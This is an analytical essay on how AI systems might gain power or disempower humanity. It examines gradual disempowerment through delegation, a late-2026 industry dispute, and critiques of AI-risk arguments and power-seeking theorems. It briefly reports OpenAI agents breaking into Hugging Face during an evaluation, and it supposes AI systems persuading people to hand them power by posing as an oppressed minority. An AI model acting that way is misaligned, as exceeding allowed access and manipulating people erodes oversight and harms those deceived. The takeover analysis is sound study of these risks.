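Economies, cultures and states give people much of what they want, partly because people deliberately influence them by voting and choosing what to buy. Kulveit and colleagues argue that much of it also happens because these systems can't run without people. An employer has to offer tolerable pay or nobody will turn up. A government needs taxpayers, clerks and soldiers, any of whom can stop cooperating. This influence is easy to overlook because nobody has seen a modern society without it.

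AI could replace workers' labor and also remove the need for their consent. For example, a model that does a clerk's work takes the place of someone who might have refused an unlawful order.

People earn wages and spend them, so companies make what people want. If AI did most of the work, wages would shrink as a share of income, and companies would increasingly serve whoever still had money, including other companies. A company that kept people in charge of its decisions would be slower than its rivals and lose business to them.

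A state that lived mainly on taxes from AI companies would have less reason to care what its other citizens thought, and if it automated its police and army, it would have less reason to fear them. It would not necessarily act on these incentives. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil, and it has remained one even though the state has a large income that doesn't depend on its citizens' work.

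The argument about culture is less familiar. Beliefs that made their followers unable to work or feed themselves would tend to die out with them. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of critical notes, accepts as one of the paper's best points that culture has had to keep people productive, and therefore alive, and that this constraint would disappear once AI did the work. AI systems would also produce much of the culture and keep people company.

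Drift in one system speeds up drift in the others. Suppose voters want a tax on automation to protect jobs. The companies that have gained most from automation can spend some of those gains on lobbying and changing public opinion. If they defeat the tax, they automate more and have more to spend next time. A remedy can also move the problem elsewhere. If the state supports everyone who has lost a job, people depend less on employers and more on the state, so it matters more that the state remains accountable to them.

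At the end of this process, people could no longer command resources or influence what happens, and might be unable to secure even food and shelter. Kulveit and colleagues think that getting each AI system to do what its designers intend would not be enough to prevent this outcome. A purchasing model that does exactly what its company wants still contributes to the process.

### Delegation as a route to power

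Handing over power also matters for a deliberate takeover. Bales's list of what would put AI systems in a good position to gain power includes the claim that people will voluntarily hand them a great deal of it. He keeps this separate from the claims that the systems will be more capable and more numerous than people.

Bales mostly sets aside the possibility that delegation alone could disempower humanity. He mentions that people might deploy AI in so many places that they could no longer understand the world well enough to shape it, which he counts as a form of disempowerment. His point about locusts, that many modest systems can together pose a serious threat, applies to humanity's influence as well as its resources, but he thinks such interactions would need a separate paper. Kulveit and colleagues describe a process of this kind, although they don't model it mathematically.

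Bales notes that, on some views, a system with illegitimate power over people dominates them even if it never uses that power. Delegated power looks legitimate at first because people agreed to it. It looks less legitimate once they can't practically withdraw their agreement, however good the system's decisions are.

### A company that delegates pricing, hiring and strategy

Suppose a company makes $25 million a year in profit selling industrial pumps. It hands pricing to an AI model, which adds $5 million a year to that profit. The sales director can reverse this in an afternoon, because the analysts who used to set prices still work there, but the company would then lose the extra $5 million a year.

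A year later the company also lets the model decide whom to hire and promote. This saves another $5 million a year, partly because the recruiters leave. The chief executive can end the arrangement with one email, but rebuilding a recruitment department takes perhaps six months. If the model has chosen a third of the staff by then, the company can't undo those choices without firing people who have done nothing wrong. The pricing analysts have found other jobs, so pricing has become harder to take back too.

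Finally the model takes over strategy. It decides which products to develop and which factories to close, and saves a further $30 million a year. Only the board, or shareholders who replace the board, can reverse this. But competitors have delegated the same decisions, prices have fallen, and the whole $40 million in annual savings now goes to customers. The company's profit is back to $25 million, and without the model it would lose $15 million a year. The directors also depend on the model for the figures they would need to judge it, and few of the remaining managers have ever written a strategy.

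The board still has the same legal rights, but using them could now bankrupt the company. The model didn't need to be more capable than a good manager or to seek control. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes the same process in whole societies. Once AI-run operations determine how fast work must be done, everyone needs more AI to keep up. Eventually, shutting off AI would cause immense harm, as shutting off a power grid would.

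The $15 million loss depends on competitors keeping their models, though. If a law made every pump maker put people back in charge of strategy, prices would rise across the industry and the company might lose little. A legislature may therefore be able to reverse the handover even when no single company can afford to do so alone.

### Owners, voters and taking power back

Someone would still own the pump company. Index fund investors seldom know what the companies in the fund are doing, but they still receive the dividends. Patel's automated firms might similarly outcompete everyone else and keep paying their shareholders. The result would then be extreme inequality among people, which is bad but different from humanity as a whole losing control.

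Kulveit and colleagues, drawing on the AI researcher Beren Millidge, reply that owning capital would not be enough. Owners depend on courts and police to enforce their claims, and on advisers to tell them what their property is doing. If AI systems did all of this work, shares would be worth something only if those systems upheld the owners' claims. This shows that ownership can't protect people by itself, but not that automated courts would stop enforcing property law, so the argument about owners depends on the argument about the state.

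*How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes a kind of corporation for AI agents, the "A-corp", and accepts that successful A-corps might lead to AIs controlling much of the economy. It argues that governments could tax and redistribute the wealth, and that people would still vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. Kulveit and colleagues argue, however, that voting might survive as a formality. An elected minister who can't follow the AI-written budget, and has no officials left who could draft another, can do little for voters who want a different one. Kulveit and colleagues favor regulating and taxing AI, but warn that limits on AI have costs, so countries that adopt them may fall behind countries that don't. This is a serious problem for rules about armies and export industries, but a smaller one for rules about schools or courts, where foreign competition matters much less.

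Some officials may also prove hard to replace. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* (2026), Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi argue that even artificial general intelligence does not promise a bureaucracy entirely without humans. If they are right, governments will still need people, who can refuse to cooperate.

The philosopher Petr Jedlička makes the most direct criticism in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026). He objects that Kulveit and colleagues count only the feedback that reinforces the drift and none that would slow it. The society they describe slides toward catastrophe without meaningful opposition, whereas real societies notice what is happening, argue about it and organize. Expectations alone can change events. If enough customers believe a bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it does fail, even if its finances were sound. Jedlička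 thinks the expectation of very advanced AI could similarly set off major social conflict before such AI exists.

Kulveit and colleagues anticipated part of this criticism. They ask whether people would notice the process and coordinate to stop it, and answer that pressure on each system spills over into the others. This explains why resistance would be difficult, but not why it would be weaker than the drift. Timing probably matters most. Strikes work only while employers need the workers, and soldiers can refuse orders only until machines replace them. If people react early, they still have the means to win. Jedlička's criticism is therefore strongest for the first stages, and weaker for a society that has already automated most of its work.

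Another objection is that people can take back whatever they delegate. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) sets a demanding standard for permanent disempowerment. People must have lost meaningful influence and also permanently lost any realistic means of restoring it. Dependence on AI or a temporary loss of control is not enough. The pump company doesn't meet this standard, since a change in the law could rescue it. Permanence is the least well supported part of Kulveit and colleagues' case, because regaining influence can become easier again after it has become hard. But a means of regaining control that nobody would use, such as switching off a country's food supply, shouldn't count as realistic.

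People might not need to take back every decision. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that humanity could keep control of the things it cares about without directly controlling AI systems. Airline passengers, for example, choose where to go without flying the plane. The comparison helps only while someone else, such as a regulator, can check that planes go where the airline says. AI systems that reliably served individual people could do some of this checking and warn them when an institution stopped serving them. That is a good reason to doubt that alignment would help as little as Kulveit and colleagues suggest.

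### The dispute of November 2026

In most of these scenarios, people lose control without choosing to. By late 2026, some people in the AI industry were discussing whether to give it up deliberately. In October, Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, gave a lecture at Harvard about what he called the industry's "silent consensus" that machines will replace people as the driving force behind society. *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (The Harvard Crimson, 2026) reports him saying that people share the intuition that this is inevitable, not that it is good. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) quotes someone building AI at a large lab who expected an AI, hopefully a benevolent one, to rule humanity. He didn't prefer this outcome, but he feared extinction more.

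On November 25 the news site Axios reported that some Anthropic employees thought humanity would, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems once it was safe to do so. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, explained their reasoning by analogy with self-driving cars. Once the cars are statistically safer than human drivers, people should drive much less. Likewise, if AI can prevent disasters better than anyone, refusing to give it control starts to look irrational or even unethical.

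Mills contrasted this view with statements by rival executives. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI." Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said, "I want people to have the agency over the future." Neither named Anthropic. Anthropic told Axios that Amodei had often advocated human control and that it trains its model Claude not to undermine human oversight.

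Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will to AI. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports that he wrote that AI should remain subject to legitimate democratic processes and that society should "never sacrifice legitimacy or self-determination at the altar of efficiency or security." He opposed letting AI govern society, but took a more mixed view of letting it complete particular tasks. *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026) gives his examples of such tasks, which were driving a car, designing a cancer drug and writing software from start to finish. He said that more freedom for AI was clearly desirable in many such cases and would save lives.

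The distinction fits some of the earlier remarks that Axios had collected. Amodei had said in February that "we really want to turn it over" to AI in life-critical and safety-critical cases, which could simply mean driving or diagnosis. In a 2024 essay, he also described one possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think makes sense to reward in people, perhaps on the basis of human values. That remark is harder to reconcile with the distinction, because deciding who gets what is a large part of governing. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* (2026) noted that his reply did not address his previous remarks.

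Amodei's line is useful for deciding who should have the final say, but delegating many tasks can amount to handing over the power to govern. The company that delegated enough tasks, such as pricing a pump or choosing an employee, ended up with a board that could barely overrule its model. Similarly, a model that assesses one mortgage application is only completing a task, but if every bank used it, it would largely determine who could buy a house, without any legislature having voted on the matter. Amodei also left room for limits on tasks, saying it might make sense to slow or stop some deployments to reduce job disruption, and to restrict AI's ability to develop more powerful systems by itself.

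The journalist Garrison Lovely (2026) argues in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* that Amodei skipped an earlier democratic decision, whether to replace people with machines. Lovely says nobody voted for that project, or would if given the chance. This fits the concern about gradual disempowerment well, since much of the loss of human power would come from private decisions to automate.

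On November 30, Altman and Greg Brockman set out OpenAI's position in *People must remain in control of the future*. They want to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Such a limit could make a forcible takeover harder, but it would do much less to prevent gradual disempowerment, because the pump company's model only had to be cheaper than its managers.

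## Inferences that fail when each word keeps one meaning

The limit Altman and Brockman propose for superintelligence could apply either to what a model can do in tests or to what it controls in the world.

Replacing each use of "intelligence", "capability" or "power" in an argument with its exact meaning exposes this kind of ambiguity, because readers can then check whether the premises are still true and the conclusion still follows. For example, a newspaper might report that a company has released its most powerful model yet, and a reader might conclude that AI now has more power than before. With the exact meanings substituted, the premise is that the model does better at more tasks than earlier models, and the conclusion is that AI controls more resources than before. The premise may well be true, but the conclusion needs a further premise, such as that customers will give the better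 model more access.

An argument that fails the test may still have a true conclusion, and adding the missing premise often repairs the argument. Other words can change meaning too. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) notes that an article by Bengio appears to use "catastrophic risk", "extreme risk" and "existential threat" as synonyms, although a catastrophe need not end the human species.

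### General and instrumental intelligence

In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, Müller and Cannon (2021) reduce the standard argument for AI risk to two premises. The first is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. The second is Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any goal. The conclusion is that superintelligent AI is an existential risk, since a system outside human control might have almost any goal.

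Müller and Cannon accept both the premise about superintelligence and the orthogonality thesis, but only by reading "intelligence" differently in each. The premise about superintelligence concerns general intelligence, the kind humans have but more of it, while the orthogonality thesis concerns instrumental intelligence, which is skill at finding the means to a given goal. Once these two senses are explicit, the premises can't be combined to support the argument's conclusion.

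Müller and Cannon then give "intelligence" the same meaning in both premises. If it means general intelligence, they argue, the system could reflect on its goals. A person raised to count grains of sand could come to doubt that this was worth doing, and they see no reason why a far more intelligent system could not. If it means only instrumental intelligence, the system might be like AlphaGo, which plays Go better than any human and threatens nobody. To become dangerous, it would have to think about things outside the game and notice, for example, that it can't win if someone turns it off. Müller and Cannon consider this ability a mark of general intelligence. They compare a foot soldier, who looks for good ways to carry out an order, with a general, who may decide to lose a battle to win the war.

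Müller and Cannon ask why a system that can widen the frame that far would stop before it questioned its own goal. People who worry about AI risk imagine a Go program that thinks of robbing a bank to bribe its opponent, or of killing everyone to improve its chances, but not one that thinks some things matter more than winning at Go. A defender of the argument could answer that no goal is really better than any other, or that the system might see what is right but have no motivation to do it. Müller and Cannon reply that either answer adds a substantial assumption that needs its own defense.

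In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, the mathematician Häggström (2021) replies that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. He can hardly think of an aspect of intelligence that would not serve some goal. Even ethical reasoning would be useful to a system that wanted people's trust, because it would help the system understand what they consider right.

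Müller and Cannon had suggested four ways in which a very intelligent system might keep pursuing a bad goal. Häggström takes a position on each:

- *The system can't reflect on its goals.* He rejects this, because a superintelligent system can by definition do any kind of thinking that people can.
- *It can reflect on them but doesn't.* He expects that it sometimes would, though how often may depend on its design.
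- *It reflects on its goal and keeps it.* He thinks this would happen in nearly every case.
- *It adopts a better goal but doesn't act on it.* He rejects this too, because a system's goal simply is whatever it acts to achieve.

To explain why the system would keep its goal, Häggström imagines an AI whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible and which considers preserving ecosystems instead. Its only standard for comparing the two goals is the number of paperclips. Switching would mean fewer paperclips, so it doesn't switch. Häggström allows for exceptions. Suppose a stronger AI threatened to destroy every paperclip it found unless the system changed its goal, and offered to maintain a heap of 10^17 paperclips if it did. The system would then change its goal because doing so would result in more paperclips.

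He answers the question about the Go program by distinguishing two senses in which a thought can be "accessible" to a system. In the first, the system can consider whether a claim is true. In the second, it can also conclude that the claim is true. A superintelligent system could consider the claim that the moon is made of green cheese, but its intelligence would keep it from believing it. Similarly, a superintelligent Go program could consider the claim that killing everyone has "negative utility", other things being equal. But if negative utility means fewer wins at Go, the claim is false, and an intelligent Go program would reject it.

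Müller and Cannon could reply that some things are bad regardless of a Go program's goals. Häggström agrees that most of his reasoning would fail if objective moral truths existed, any sufficiently intelligent agent could discover them, and any agent that discovered them would act on them. He calls this the Moral Realism Tall Order and is skeptical of it. He also admits that his case is partly circular. He had argued that a system which gave up paperclips for something worthier never had paperclips as its final goal. This assumes that stable final goals are possible, which is part of the theory he is defending.

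Even the Tall Order might not protect people, because the true morality might not favor their survival. Häggström recalls Bostrom's example in which morality requires as much pleasure as possible. A superintelligent system would then have a reason to replace human brains with something that produced pleasure more efficiently. Bostrom suggested a compromise in which people would keep the Milky Way.

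Häggström gives the Tall Order a probability between zero and one, which lowers the chance of catastrophe without eliminating it. He takes "risk" to mean any probability above zero.

His reply answers the charge of equivocation. In both premises, "intelligence" can mean cognitive ability that serves any goal, and a system can reflect on a goal without giving it up. But the conclusion he defends is weak, since a risk above zero could be one in a billion. (His own estimate for the next hundred years is around 10 percent, for reasons he gives elsewhere.) A stronger conclusion needs a premise about which goals real systems are likely to have, since a superintelligent paperclip maximizer could be possible even if training rarely produced one. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* notes that Stuart Armstrong, another writer on AI risk, stated the thesis in a way that blurs possibility and likelihood.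 He seems to have meant that few combinations of high intelligence and motivation are impossible, but his words more naturally suggest that all combinations are about equally likely.

The substitution test also reveals a problem in the first premise. "Out of human control" is a claim about power, and Müller and Cannon support it only by noting that entities more intelligent than humans are hard to control. Even if the laptop model were far more intelligent than its users, they could still close the laptop unless it persuaded them not to. The argument therefore also needs a premise about access.

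### From better machines to a dominant one

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good imagined a machine that could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever." Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design even better machines. He thought an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow and leave human intelligence far behind.

Good's definition implies that the machine is better at design than any one person. But large organizations with a great deal of computing power build AI systems, so a machine could be a better designer than each of their engineers and still make slower progress than all of them together. The definition also doesn't specify how much each machine would improve on the last, or how quickly. Grace (2022) points out in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* that technology already helps to improve technology,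 so the existence of a feedback loop doesn't show that it is fast.

The philosopher David Chalmers tried to fill part of the gap by proposing that a designer's skill at designing intelligent systems grows in proportion to any increase in its intelligence. As evidence, he compared Alan Turing with an average person. He considered the difference between them relatively small, yet Turing's work led to the computer and the average person's led to nothing important.

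Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, objects that Chalmers switches between intelligence and design ability. Many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than Turing but much worse at designing computers. Chalmers could restate the argument using only design ability, but it isn't obvious that Turing's computers had any, or that the gap between Turing and an average person was small. Turing is also a single case from the early days of computing, when the easiest discoveries were still available. Rapid growth may not last. A famous 1960 model extrapolated the trend in world population and predicted an infinite population by 2026.

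Measuring intelligence by hardware creates a different problem. The best circuits had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence had grown in proportion, computers would have become about 33 million times more intelligent. Thorstad asks what "intelligent" could mean if this is true and a system a thousand times more intelligent than a person would also be almost godlike. The question is hard to answer because any meaning loose enough to fit the growth seems to imply little about control.

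Thorstad's other objections, including bottlenecks and the increasing difficulty of finding good ideas, mostly concern how long rapid improvement could continue. Benthall (2015), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, examines the same issue using a formula from Bostrom's book:

**rate of change in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance**

Optimization power here means the effort that goes into improving the system, which is narrower than Yudkowsky's sense. Recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Suppose the effort is always twice the system's intelligence, and recalcitrance stays at 10. Intelligence then grows exponentially, by 20 points a month when it stands at 100 and by 200 points a month when it stands at 1,000.

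But suppose improvements become harder to find as the system gets better, so that recalcitrance is 10 plus the system's intelligence. The system then gains about 1.8 points a month at 100 and just under 2 points a month at 1,000. It never gains more than 2 points a month, however intelligent it becomes, so it keeps improving itself without an intelligence explosion.

Benthall then replaces "intelligence" with something more specific, the ability to predict, and asks how a system could predict better by changing only itself. It could calculate more accurately, until its calculations were perfect, and faster, up to the limit of its hardware. It could not sensibly choose better starting assumptions, because it would need data to know which ones were better, and new data has to come from outside the system.

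Benthall concludes that self-modification alone faces barriers too high for an intelligence explosion, but acknowledges that the argument is not decisive. Its main weakness is that it identifies a limit without showing how close existing systems are to it. A system that made poor use of its data and hardware could improve enormously before reaching that limit. The argument is more convincing about access. To keep improving, a system will eventually need more data and better hardware, which the laptop model could not get just by rewriting its code.

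The final step goes from an intelligence explosion to control of the world, and Benthall provisionally grants it. Thorstad points out that anyone who drops the claim of an explosion needs to argue more for this step, because slower progress gives rivals time to compete and people time to react. Hacking, money and social influence could cause disasters, but an existential catastrophe is much larger. Even deliberately using every existing nuclear weapon to kill everyone would probably fall far short of one.

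A defensible version of Good's argument would include the premises that AI systems will outdo entire laboratories at AI research, that their improvements will not become too much harder to find, that they will get the hardware and data they need, and that their rivals will fall too far behind to stop them. All of this is possible, but very little of it follows from AI systems being better at design than any one person.

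### From seeking power to getting it

An AI system that tries to gain power may fail. Bostrom's terms make this easy to forget, because his list of superpowers closely resembles his list of things that most agents would want. Benthall notes that "technology research" is on the first list and "technological perfection" is on the second. A company may badly want better technology and still be poor at research.

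Mathematical results about power-seeking can encourage a similar mistake. In the best-known work, Alexander Turner and colleagues (2021) define an agent's power roughly as how well it could expect to do if its goals were uncertain. In one of their examples, an agent can enter either of two rooms or shut down. It can move between several states in either room, but if it shuts down it stays in one state forever. Entering a room is therefore better than shutting down for most ways of assigning rewards to the states. Turner and colleagues conjecture that agents will also tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others.

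In his paper on instrumental convergence, Thorstad shows how little control this kind of power may involve. He replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, the theorem implies that most ways of assigning rewards favor going there. The agent would have many options there but no control over anything outside. A defender of the theorem might object that any sophisticated agent would regard all those states as much the same. Thorstad sympathizes, but if the objection holds, counting states is also a poor guide to whether an agent would avoid shutdown.

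*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) defends a more limited claim. Tarsney counts an agent as more powerful if it can bring about a wider range of results. He proves that, under several precise definitions of power, an agent with randomly chosen goals is at least as likely to choose the more powerful position as the less powerful one. But he also proves that no ranking with this property covers every pair of options. An agent that is happy with almost anything mainly wants to prevent a few terrible outcomes, while one that dislikes almost everything wants to bring about its few favorites. So we can't always tell which position will attract an agent without knowing something about its goals.

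This difficulty disappears if an agent could get absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No position is better for reaching the agent's goals, whatever they are. Near-absolute power is nearly as attractive, unless getting it would require large sacrifices or the agent already expects to do well without it. In a world of many strong rivals, where no agent can hope to get close to absolute power, Tarsney thinks the theory may be of relatively little use for predicting what AI systems would do.

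His result means that the order of the argument matters. Someone who argues that AI systems will get power because they will seek it is relying on a prediction that is most reliable when the systems already have a good chance of success. That chance depends on their access and the opposition they face, so the argument needs separate evidence for it.

As Bales pointed out, one party can gain power without anyone else losing it. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who like the same toppings and would each give way if anyone suggested something else. Each of them has absolute power over the pizza. When people want different things and won't give way, one person's power comes partly at the expense of the others. A sound argument for disempowerment therefore needs premises that AI systems' goals conflict with human control, that the systems have enough access to make a serious attempt, and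 that resistance fails. Carlsmith's premises already separate the attempt from its success.

### From many systems to one

Suppose that for every kind of cognitive work, some AI system does it better than any person. It doesn't follow that one AI system outperforms humanity. A different system may be best at each kind of work, and each may be good at only a few things. The premise is also about individuals working alone, while outperforming humanity means outperforming billions of people with their institutions and machines, including other AI systems.

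Grace argues that the usual case for AI risk underestimates the difference between intelligence and power. A genius in the Stone Age might struggle all day to get a pot of water, while an average American today can order drinks from across the ocean. The American benefits from other people's accumulated knowledge and from systems, such as banks, that help strangers cooperate. An AI system as intelligent as one person would need similar access to society to have similar power.

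Grace makes the same point about research. The Manhattan Project took a hundred thousand people several years, even with the brilliant mathematician John von Neumann among them. We shouldn't expect a system somewhat more intelligent than a person to design better weapons by itself than a hundred thousand people can. She notes an exception for work that depends on a few outstanding individuals. If several mathematicians can solve level 9 problems and nobody can solve level 10, an AI only slightly better than the best human could surpass all of humanity on this measure by solving the first level 10 problem.

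She lists several other gaps:

- **Tools:** like Narayanan and Kapoor, Grace compares AI systems with people who use AI. An AI agent that made art in 2022 would have been much faster than an artist of 2015, but perhaps hardly faster than an artist of 2022 with an image generator.
- **Trust:** if people can't tell what an AI system wants, they have a reason to give important work to someone else, even at some cost in quality.
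- **Headroom:** some tasks leave little room for improvement. Forks are already nearly as good as forks can be, and superb AI prosecutors might face equally superb AI defense lawyers.
- **Earnings:** if the owners of AI systems keep what the systems earn, the systems don't accumulate wealth.
- **Quantity:** AI systems that together were only slightly more capable than von Neumann probably couldn't take over the world. Systems with the combined ability of a million modern civilizations probably could.

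Grace thinks these gaps might be filled. She suspects that many tasks could be done much better than people do them, and that AI systems would be better than people at absorbing information and at coordinating. If she is right about coordination, it matters more than the other two points, because it could let many separate systems act almost like a single system.

She also runs the whole argument with "corporation" in place of "AI system". Corporations pursue goals that differ from human goals and can do far more than any individual, yet we don't generally expect them to destroy humanity. One might reply that corporations consist of people, who can hold them back. This is a good reply, but it changes the argument, because the danger from AI would then come partly from its ability to act without human workers, not from superior performance alone.

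The best way to repair the argument is to drop the claim about a single system. Karnofsky compares humanity with a whole population of AI copies, so he mainly has to show that the copies would cooperate. Anyone who defends the claim about a single system has to show that the system would outperform both people and other AI systems.

### Two inferences to safety

People who doubt that AI is dangerous can make the same kind of mistake, for example by arguing that a system is harmless because it controls nothing now. The premise is about the system's present power, but the conclusion is about what it could do later. Grace imagines AI systems that own no property, can't vote, earn nothing and are widely distrusted, but are very persuasive speakers. There would be a constant risk that people would willingly hand them power, perhaps because the systems claimed to be a suffering and oppressed minority.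 A system could also take access that nobody had given it, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation.

A system that controls nothing can also do harm through the people who follow its advice. The inference works if the system can't break out of its computer, its users check its answers before acting on them, and nobody will give it more access. These conditions may hold this year for a well-guarded model running on a laptop, but someone would have to recheck them whenever its users, tools or abilities changed.

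The other argument is that an AI system doesn't truly understand anything and therefore can't gain control. "Understand" may refer to conscious experience, or to what philosophers call intentionality, the way a thought is about something. In passages that Müller and Cannon quote, Bostrom leaves open whether a superintelligent system would be conscious. Contrary to the philosopher John Searle, he believes a machine could have "true intentionality", but he considers the question irrelevant to his argument. He is right that it makes no difference here, because a chess program can beat a grandmaster without any information about the world beyond the board, or even about what the pieces look like.

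"Understand" can also mean having a good enough model of the world to predict and plan. In this sense the premise matters, since a system that can't anticipate people's reactions will have trouble outmaneuvering them. But the premise is then a claim about what a particular system can do, and philosophical arguments that machines lack consciousness don't support it. People could also still hand power to a system that understands poorly, as in the example of a random program with the ministry's veto.

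| Inference | Shift in meaning | Missing premise | Is there a defensible repair? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligent AI could have any goal, so it is an existential risk | "Intelligence" changes from general ability to skill at reaching a given goal | Training is likely to produce harmful goals, and people can't contain the system | Yes, with one broad sense of intelligence and separate evidence about goals and access |
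| AI can design better AI, so it will dominate the world | Being better at design becomes being more intelligent, then having control | Improvement stays fast, hardware and data are available, and rivals fall behind | Yes, but it needs strong assumptions about speed and competition |
| AI will seek power, so it will get it | Trying to gain power, or having many options, becomes controlling resources | The system has enough access, and resistance fails | Yes, for particular systems in particular positions |
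| AI systems outperform people, so one system outperforms humanity | Many systems become one, and individuals become humanity with its tools | One system is ahead of all the others, or many cooperate | Yes, more easily for cooperating systems than for a single one |
| It controls nothing now, so it is harmless | Present power becomes future harm | It can't gain access, and people check its advice | Only for a well-isolated system, while the conditions last |
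| It doesn't truly understand, so it can't gain control | Consciousness becomes the ability to predict and plan | Gaining control requires consciousness | No, though evidence of poor planning can support a narrower claim if nobody hands over control |

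## Whether more intelligent people, societies and species hold more power

People who disagree about whether intelligence brings power usually argue from human examples, such as whether cleverer people rise higher, whether countries with higher test scores do better, or why humans rule over chimpanzees. They often switch between these questions, as Patel's readers did when they answered a point about presidents with one about lions. But a person competes for positions in a society that already exists, while a species has to build the society first, so intelligence could matter a great deal in one case and little in the other.

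### People

In research on individuals, "intelligence" means cognitive ability as measured by tests. Strenze's dissertation, *Intelligence and socioeconomic success* (2015), includes his 2007 meta-analysis of studies that tested people when they were young and looked at their careers years later. In the best of these studies, which tested people before age 19 and measured their success after age 29, intelligence had a correlation of .56 with education, .45 with occupational status and .23 with income, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The income figure comes from 15 samples with 29,152 people. Squared, it means that differences in intelligence correspond to about 5 percent of the variation in income. Parents' income predicts income about as well, with a correlation of .20 across all the studies.

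Income is only a rough stand-in for power. Strenze also lists results from other meta-analyses, and some of their outcomes are closer to power:

| Outcome | Correlation with intelligence |
|---|---|
| Productivity of the group a person leads | .33 |
| Promotions at work | .28 |
| Becoming the leader of a group | .25 |
| Popularity within a group | .10 |
| Success in negotiation | .07 |

These figures come from different methods, so small gaps between them mean little. Still, test scores barely predict how popular people are or how well they negotiate, and both are useful to anyone who wants other people's cooperation.

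Averages over a whole population may not apply to the few people who hold much of the power. Sweden has unusually good data on them, because for decades its military tested nearly every young man. In *Are CEOs born leaders?*, Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer (2018) matched the test results of 1.3 million men at age 18 with their later careers. About 26,000 of them became chief executives. The median chief executive of a large company (one with more than $1.3 billion in assets) had a higher cognitive score than 83 percent of the men, was taller than 74 percent, and scored higher than 92 percent on "noncognitive ability", a psychologist's rating of qualities such as emotional stability and willingness to take responsibility.

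Patel suspected that extreme power has less to do with abstract reasoning than with height. Swedish data on chief executives suggest the opposite, although running a company is not extreme power. When Adams and colleagues calculated how much each trait counted toward becoming a chief executive, cognitive ability got 31 percent of the weight, height 12 percent and noncognitive ability 58 percent.

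Even together, the three traits leave most of the outcome unexplained. More than 60,000 men had a better combination of them than the median chief executive of a large company. These executives earned about 12 times as much as the general population, and the traits accounted for only about a tenth of that premium. Adams and colleagues conclude that the traits seem necessary but not sufficient for reaching the top. Ownership can partly make up for weaker traits. Founders and heirs who ran their family's company scored about half a standard deviation (7 or 8 IQ points) lower in cognitive ability than the chief executives of nonfamily companies.

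Elected office is a more direct form of power, since it comes with authority. *Who Becomes a Politician?* (Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues, 2017) covers everyone who ran for municipal or national office in Sweden between 1982 and 2010, more than 200,000 people. It uses the military's scores for the men born from 1951 to 1980. Mayors scored 0.68 standard deviations above the average man, and members of parliament scored about 0.84 above, which is roughly the 80th percentile.

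A privileged childhood could produce both high cognitive scores and a political career. To test this, Dal Bó and colleagues compared elected politicians with their siblings. The politicians' lead over their siblings was 70 percent as large as their lead over the population, so family background can't explain most of it. But the scores don't follow power very closely. Doctors outscored every group of politicians, and members of parliament outscored mayors, although Swedes commonly regard a mayor as more influential than an ordinary member of parliament.

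Researchers disagree about whether intelligence still matters among the most successful people. In *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners*, Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol (2023) studied about 59,000 Swedish men. Average cognitive ability scores rose with earnings up to about €60,000 a year. Above that, they leveled off at one standard deviation above the mean, and the top 1 percent of earners scored slightly lower than the men just below them. They found a similar but weaker pattern for prestige. According to Linköping University (2023), differences in prestige between accountants, doctors, judges, members of parliament and similar professionals were unrelated to their cognitive ability.

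Bernt Bratsberg, Ole Rogeberg and Marko Terviö found no such plateau in Finland and Norway. In the abstract quoted by Marginal Revolution's *IQ matters more at the very top* (2024), they report that average ability rises most steeply among the highest earners. Some high-scoring men earned very little, but hardly any of the top earners had the lowest scores. This fits the idea that high earnings require some ability but that more ability doesn't guarantee them. In *On the Shape of the Ability-Earnings Relation* (2023), Terviö had compared the Finnish data directly with the Swedish data. The two countries looked remarkably similar below the top tenth of earners but diverged above it, and he could not explain why.

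The disagreement is more about the shape of the curve than its height. In Terviö's Finnish data, the average score of the top 1 percent of earners was at the 80th percentile, not far from the Swedish plateau. In both countries, most of the highest earners are not among the very cleverest men. These registry studies all cover men in rich, stable Nordic countries, so they may be a poor guide to who gains power in a dictatorship or a civil war.

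### Beyond the human range

The correlation between intelligence and success depends on how much intelligence affects success and on how much intelligence varies within the sample. Strenze left out studies that covered only college students or a single occupation, because people in such groups have similar scores, which shrinks the correlation. If intelligence had the same effect on income in two groups, but scores in one were half as spread out, a correlation of .23 in the more varied group would correspond to about .12 in the other.

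Humanity may be a narrow sample of possible minds. Given a correlation of .23 between intelligence and income, and treating income as normally distributed, someone one standard deviation more intelligent than a rival would earn more about 57 percent of the time. If the relationship stayed linear, someone 20 standard deviations ahead would earn more over 99.9 percent of the time. The weak correlation among people is therefore compatible with a large enough gap in intelligence being decisive.

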